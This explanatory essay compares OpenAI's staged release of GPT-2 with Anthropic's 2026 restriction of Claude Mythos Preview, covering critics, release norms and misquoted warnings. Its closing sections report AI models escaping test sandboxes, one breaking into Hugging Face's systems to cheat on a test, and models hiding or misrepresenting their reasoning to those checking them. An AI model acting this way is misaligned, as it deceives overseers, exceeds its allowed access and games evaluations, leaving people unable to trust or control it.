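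Salesforce's researchers argued for this view in a paper that accompanied CTRL. They noted that a large model costs a great deal to train, while adapting BERT to a standard reading test costs about $3. The people who adapt a model therefore strongly influence its effects, and the researchers concluded that its makers should not be the focus of governance. Robin used the same gap in costs to argue the opposite. If anyone can adapt a model for a few dollars, a laboratory that uploads the weights gives up its only chance to influence what happens next. Robin's argument is the better one when few others can build the model, but it is much weaker once a copy is online.

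A third group of critics worried about how public alarm would affect science, which explains much of their anger at OpenAI's dealings with the press. Others thought society should take part in the decision itself. Salesforce claimed to have done this by consulting the Partnership on AI, whose members include many non-profits. But Shevlane, who calls the exercise "theatrical", learned that only the Partnership's own staff had taken part, and that they had asked Salesforce to make this clearer in its paper.

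That criticism of Salesforce is fair, but the idea behind the claim deserves more respect. EFF made a similar demand of OpenAI in February. It wrote that no single organisation could judge the ethics of its own work objectively, and asked laboratories to consult a wider range of researchers and policy experts before acting. Shevlane's interviews are good evidence of how critics reasoned, but they can't show how many researchers held each view.

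### The panel discussion

OpenAI's staff and some of their critics debated the decision on Sam Charrington's programme less than two weeks after the announcement. According to TWIML's *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019), Charrington wanted to explore the issues with more nuance than a tweet allows. Amanda Askell and Brundage represented OpenAI. TWIML introduced the other guests, Anima Anandkumar, Monarch, and independent machine learning researcher Stephen Merity, as some of the most outspoken voices in the online argument.

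VentureBeat reported that Askell and Brundage defended the decision by saying OpenAI was not highly confident that people would do more good than harm with the model. This reversed the usual burden of proof, under which AI researchers published a model unless someone had a strong reason not to.

Anandkumar called the approach counterproductive. She argued that closing off research wouldn't help "even if there is" a threat, because so many of the ideas were already public. Her argument and OpenAI's could both be correct, since a laboratory may have good reason to worry about a model and still be unable to keep it from people who might misuse it.

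A few days earlier, Monarch had left readers to decide whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but praised it for making an informed decision instead of "blindly following the trend" of releasing everything. He had faced such decisions himself when he ran a language technology company, which the Saudi government approached three times for help in monitoring social media. The stated purpose was to help people who were complaining about the government, but the company refused because the same system would have identified dissidents.

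He was harder on OpenAI's research. He thought the company could have tested within a couple of days whether a program could recognise GPT-2's text, and he complained that it had studied only English, so it had learned nothing about the risk in hundreds of other languages. He had seen false reports of violence circulate during elections in Sierra Leone, and people responsible for fighting fake news at large social media companies had privately admitted to him that they couldn't identify it in most of the country's languages.

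The Next Web described the panellists as polite and rational, but neither it nor VentureBeat reported any agreement between them. Their views did overlap on the lack of rules. Merity had said of responsible disclosure that "None of us have any consensus on what we're doing", and OpenAI had written something similar in its announcement. Monarch said that most people he had worked with had never had to consider whether a model was too sensitive to share.

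Supporters and critics were also closer on access than the quarrel on Twitter suggested. OpenAI's staff were already considering giving vetted outsiders access. Zelikman, who supported the decision, and EFF, which criticised how OpenAI had handled it, both wanted researchers to have some form of access. That would also have met part of Anandkumar's objection, though the students and academics she spoke for would probably have had the most trouble passing the vetting.

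## Why is GPT-2 still cited when a lab withholds a model?

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on 5 November 2019 for reasons similar to those its critics had raised in February. It wanted to help people detect the model's output, which was one reason Rowan Zellers had wanted such models made public. OpenAI also conceded that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release". It still defended the nine months of staged release as a "test case" for laboratories with more powerful models.

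The headlines made the release sound as if OpenAI had backed down. The Verge ran *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019), although in the article it correctly explained that OpenAI had withheld the model for fear of misuse. The Next Web, which had complained in February about other outlets' shallow headlines, ran *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Neither headline showed that OpenAI had been working towards a full release since May.

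Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said in 2019 that staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2 because others could replicate the work so easily, but that it might set a precedent for later projects. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* repeated the remark in 2026.

The clearest changes of mind on record came from people who had made the decision. Looking back after five years, Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, described the OpenAI staff of 2019, himself included, as "wild-eyed technologists" who had made "some very confident claims". This was a little harsh, since OpenAI had admitted uncertainty several times in its February post. In a passage that Willison quotes, Clark also doubted that forecasters could judge the scale and severity of a harm any better than its timing. Sam Altman's remark about "a misplaced worry" followed in 2026. The critics had less to reconsider,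 because OpenAI released the full model and no disaster followed.

### What the dispute changed

In August 2019 OpenAI predicted that staged release, combined with sharing models privately with partners, would become "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". Clark had presented it to the US Congress in June as a prototype for responsible norms.

The Partnership on AI's work on publication norms has the firmest link to GPT-2. OpenAI co-hosted the first dinner on the subject in March 2019, and in November it said it would continue what it began with GPT-2 through the Partnership's project. But the Partnership could only advise. When Salesforce consulted it before releasing CTRL, its staff made no recommendation either way.

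The link to impact statements is looser. In 2020 the NeurIPS conference required authors to add a statement about their work's possible effects on society, including harmful ones. This resembles the safety checklist that Ryan Lowe had proposed a year earlier, and many of the people who submitted papers had just watched the quarrel over GPT-2. But resemblance and timing are weak evidence of a cause. Researchers had also spent years exposing biased systems in courts, banks and hiring, which was reason enough for a conference to ask about harm. Impact statements also don't restrict anything, since authors describe the risks and publish the work anyway.

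OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3's weights and sell access through an interface mattered most in practice. Customers send text to the company's computers and get text back, so the company can watch for abuse, cut off a customer or add a safeguard later. This addresses the 2019 worry that nobody can recall a released model. Altman has said that GPT-2 taught the company to release its systems step by step, which is stronger evidence of a link between the two than the order of events. But OpenAI also needed revenue by 2020, and it could hardly have charged much for a model that anyone could download. It would probably have sold access to GPT-3 even if nobody had worried about GPT-2.

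The Decoder concludes that staged release "didn't catch on" and that laboratories instead learned to test a model, add safeguards and then ship it. This is right about publishing progressively larger sets of weights, as OpenAI did in 2019. It is less accurate about the other half of OpenAI's prediction, because laboratories kept giving new systems to a few chosen partners before everyone else. They now mostly stage releases by who may use a model rather than by its size.

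### The terms of the Mythos restriction

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted defenders to have the model first.

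The restriction had these terms:

- Eleven outside partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use the model for defensive security work. So could more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.
- Anthropic would pay for up to $100 million of this use. After that, participants would pay $25 for every million pieces of text they sent and $125 for every million they got back.
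- Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.
- It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Its "eventual goal" was to let people use models of that class widely, once it had safeguards that blocked the most dangerous output. It would try out those safeguards on a less capable model first.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, is more restrained than most of the coverage. It attributes the decision "largely" to the model's hacking abilities. A footnote adds that the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, and the report concludes overall that "catastrophic risks remain low". Anthropic was therefore claiming that attackers could do serious damage with the model if they got it before defenders did, a much weaker claim than that the model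 threatened humanity.

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that if a user asks for help with certain risky tasks in hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners. In October it opened a programme that security professionals can apply to, with three levels of access.

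### Why people reached for GPT-2

GPT-2 is an easy comparison because the story is short and its outcome is known. Santa Clara University also turned the November 2019 release into a classroom case in which students weigh the decision by rights, fairness, utility, the common good and virtue. Slate's old article on GPT-2 was circulating again on a link-sharing site in the month of the Mythos announcement.

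Some of the same people were also involved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was OpenAI's research director in 2019 and signed the GPT-2 post, as did his sister Daniela Amodei and Clark, who both later helped found Anthropic. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, published when Fable 5 came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed to the three names and wrote that Anthropic had "played the media like a fiddle", a routine he traced back to 2019.

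Others made the same comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. *Mythical monster* (2026), an article in The Economist, recalled that Amodei had wanted the world to have time to prepare for GPT-2, and that far more powerful models had since appeared "without unleashing Armageddon". It still said he might have a point this time. Armageddon is a poor test of the 2019 warning, which was about spam, impersonation and fake news. The Decoder considered the new warning better founded because Anthropic had offered "concrete findings".

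These are the main differences between the two cases:

| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders got | The paper and the smallest version's weights | Use of the model for selected organisations, no weights |
| Main fear | Cheap fake text | Attacks through unknown flaws in software |
| Evidence offered | Test scores and samples of prose | Flaws in widely used programs, tests of working attacks |
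| Who could act on the warning | Readers and websites in general | The people who maintain the affected programs |
| Condition for wider release | None given | Safeguards that block the most dangerous output |

### Quotations that nobody said

Much of the argument in 2026 rests on a phrase that OpenAI never used, "too dangerous to release". The Decoder puts it in quotation marks as OpenAI's own declaration about GPT-2. Marcus refers to a "GPT-2 is too dangerous to release blog post", although OpenAI gave the post a different title and wrote only of "malicious applications". By 2026, anyone looking for a source could find plenty of respectable articles that attributed the phrase to OpenAI, although it came from headline writers.

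The same thing then happened to Anthropic. Fortune published Nolan (2026), *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, with a photo caption stating that the company had "initially deemed the model too dangerous to release". Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing doesn't contain that phrase. The caption also treats two models as one. According to Anthropic's technical report on the June release, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of a new model. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, and it released Fable 5 with blocks on the tasks that had worried it in April. It is therefore wrong to say that Anthropic released the model it had called too dangerous. The claim that OpenAI refused to release GPT-2 at all in February 2019 is also wrong, because anyone could download the smallest version.

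In November 2026 a paraphrase again turned into a quotation, this time within hours. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that many staff at the two companies doubted whether anyone could safely release their strongest models. Its headlines called the models "too unsafe" and "too powerful". Later that day, Raw Story published *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026), whose full headline put "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks, as if the staff had said it. In the article, the phrase comes from a social media post by a progressive news outlet that was mocking the companies.

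These errors affect the argument. If OpenAI had declared GPT-2 too dangerous for the public and then released it nine months later, it would have been either wrong or insincere. It actually said it was worried, unsure and running an experiment. Critics can fairly call that position vague, but it is much harder to refute.

### "GPT-2 was harmless, so this is hype"

The most common lesson people draw from the episode is that OpenAI called GPT-2 dangerous, it turned out to be harmless, and so people should discount similar claims today. This reasoning holds only if three things are true. GPT-2 must have been harmless, which is probably close to right, although nobody could see what well-funded groups did with it. OpenAI must have predicted serious harm from GPT-2 in particular, which it mostly did not. And the new warning must resemble the old one closely enough for the old one's failure to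 count against it.

Even if all of that holds, the conclusion is too strong. A warning is a piece of evidence, and its value depends on how much more often the laboratory warns about dangerous models than about harmless ones. In the notation of probability, where $D$ means that a model is dangerous, $H$ that it is harmless and $W$ that the laboratory warns about it,

$$\frac{P(D \mid W)}{P(H \mid W)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(W \mid D)}{P(W \mid H)}$$

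Suppose someone thinks one new model in ten is dangerous. If a laboratory warns about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, its warning should raise that person's estimate of the danger from 10% to 50%. If it warns about 90% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones, the estimate should rise only to about 14%. If it warns about every model, the estimate should stay at 10%. A record of false alarms can therefore make a warning useless, but only other evidence about the model can justify an estimate below 10%.

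GPT-2 is only one case, and Anthropic had not routinely withheld models. Mythos Preview was the first model for which it had published such a technical report without offering the model for general sale. If Anthropic regularly used danger to sell its models, it would presumably have withheld one sooner. But its staff often warn about AI in general, and a listener who counts all those warnings will think its record is worse.

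The more important difference is that people could check some of the Mythos evidence without trusting anyone's judgement of the risk. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The maintainers of both projects fixed the flaws. The Decoder reports that in a test with known weaknesses in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous best model produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. OpenAI had offered no comparable demonstration that anyone could do harm with GPT-2.

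Most readers could check only a small part of this in April. Anthropic withheld the details of many flaws until their maintainers had repaired them, and published a cryptographic hash of each description. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if the document is altered. When Anthropic later reveals a flaw, readers can use the hash to confirm that the description was written in April. Until then, outsiders can't use it to judge how serious the flaw is. The secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the details would have helped attackers, but it left the public relying on the company's word for most of the thousands of flaws it claimed to have found.

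People outside Anthropic had reached similar views about the trend. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that AI-written security reports had been "slop" until about a month earlier, when "the world switched" and they became good. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Neither was judging Mythos Preview, so their accounts are evidence that AI had become good at finding flaws, but little evidence of how far ahead this model was. A WaveSpeed blog post mentions a more direct test for the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a full simulated takeover of a network. That report is second-hand, but a government body has less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate the model's abilities.

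In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the developer Simon Willison found the risks credible and called the extra time for defenders "a reasonable trade-off". The Decoder also quotes his remark that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz". These views are compatible, because a true warning can also bring a lab publicity.

Critics said in 2019 that withholding GPT-2 was futile because others would soon build it, and that objection has held up better than the charge of hype. Outside testimony about AI's skill at finding flaws suggests that Anthropic's lead would not last long either. Willison pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding security holes. Anthropic agreed that such abilities would soon spread, and gave this as its reason for hurrying. A short delay is more useful in this case than it was with GPT-2, because a maintainer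 can repair a software flaw within a month of hearing about it, whereas nobody could have made people less willing to believe GPT-2's text in that time. But the delay helps only with flaws that somebody has found and fixed, and only where users install the fix. Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a publicly known Windows flaw, and anyone slow to update would be exposed to such an attack.

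The June release is the best evidence for Marcus's side. In only nine weeks, Anthropic went from having no adequate safeguards to selling a model with them at twice the price of its Opus models. But Anthropic had said in April that it meant to do this once its safeguards were ready, so the release doesn't show that the warning was false. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that staff and outside testers had tried to break the safeguards, and that the company had set them to block too much rather than too little. If users could easily get around them anyway, Anthropic was either reckless to release the model in June or had exaggerated its danger in April.

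The sceptics are right that Anthropic had more to gain from alarm than OpenAI did in 2019. OpenAI gave GPT-2 away, while Anthropic was selling access to Mythos within the programme and preparing products based on the same class of model. Anthropic also gave access first to some of the largest companies in the world, which recalls Anima Anandkumar's complaint about academics' access to GPT-2, though it did donate $4 million to groups that secure open-source software and let maintainers apply for access. These are good reasons to ask for evidence and to ask who else has seen it, but they don't justify ignoring the evidence when it arrives.

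### When the worry is about the model itself

GPT-2 is even less useful for understanding the fears Mills reported in November 2026. More than two dozen people told Axios about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI over models much stronger than any they had released. Some wanted the companies to keep such models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones. The sources said the models were hard or even impossible to control in some tests, and sometimes hid their reasoning or produced a misleading version of it to satisfy the people checking.

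In 2019 the danger of GPT-2 lay entirely in what people might do with it. It could only continue a text, so a lab could deal with the whole risk by keeping the weights private. Newer models write and run programs, and can act on other computers. An early version of Mythos Preview escaped the sealed environment where Anthropic was testing it, reached the internet, and posted details of its escape on public websites. Raw Story mentions a worse case from 2026, in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test.

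Withholding a model does little about this kind of risk. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company's responsibility starts in training. Someone who calls these warnings a repeat of GPT-2 is comparing the fear that generated text would mislead readers with a fear about machines that have already broken into something.

Mills's sources were anonymous, and nobody outside the companies can examine the models they described. Their accounts could also make the companies' products sound impressive, as critics said of OpenAI in 2019. But many of the sources accused their own executives of being out of touch, or feared that they would put profit before safety, and an advertisement would be unlikely to include such criticism. The report also had a political effect that GPT-2 never had. Within hours, a Democratic congressman and a senator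 called for action, and the congressman wanted the public to hear from the employees directly. Eric Zelikman had hoped in 2019 that a flat refusal would move lawmakers in this way.

### Did GPT-2 vindicate caution?

People who defend withholding a model sometimes cite GPT-2 as a good precedent. They say OpenAI saw the danger of machine-written text before anyone else, acted carefully, and set the example that Anthropic followed in 2026. This claim deserves as much suspicion as the charge that OpenAI was hyping its model.

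Nobody has shown that the delay prevented any harm, and OpenAI's own search for misuse couldn't settle the question. Later misuse of better models doesn't do much to settle it either, because a forecast that something bad will eventually happen with some model is almost certain to come true. Clark himself concluded that forecasters get the timing, scale and severity wrong, and a lab has to get those right when it decides whether to withhold a particular model.

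The argument that GPT-2 served as a rehearsal is better. OpenAI's staff had said they wanted practice before a case that mattered, and seven years later three signatories of the GPT-2 post, Clark and the Amodeis, were at Anthropic when it faced one. They probably learned something from 2019. Anthropic's plan avoided several faults that critics had found in OpenAI's. Anthropic gave the model to people who could act on the warning, published detailed evidence, and said what would have to change before a wider release. But the announcement of Project Glasswing doesn't mention GPT-2, and its main ideas, telling maintainers about flaws privately and publishing details after the flaws are fixed, are standard in computer security. Anthropic could have arrived at the same plan even if OpenAI had released everything in February 2019.

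Withholding GPT-2 may have been useful practice, but it also damaged OpenAI's credibility. People who cite GPT-2 to dismiss the 2026 warnings often misquote OpenAI, but the company made itself easy to misquote. It raised the alarm through newspapers about a model whose dangers it had barely studied, and in February 2019 it did not say what evidence would change its mind. By August it had partly corrected this, saying that malicious use of the second-largest version or a partner's findings could alter its plan to release the full one. Outsiders could have checked that later policy, but few people remember it.
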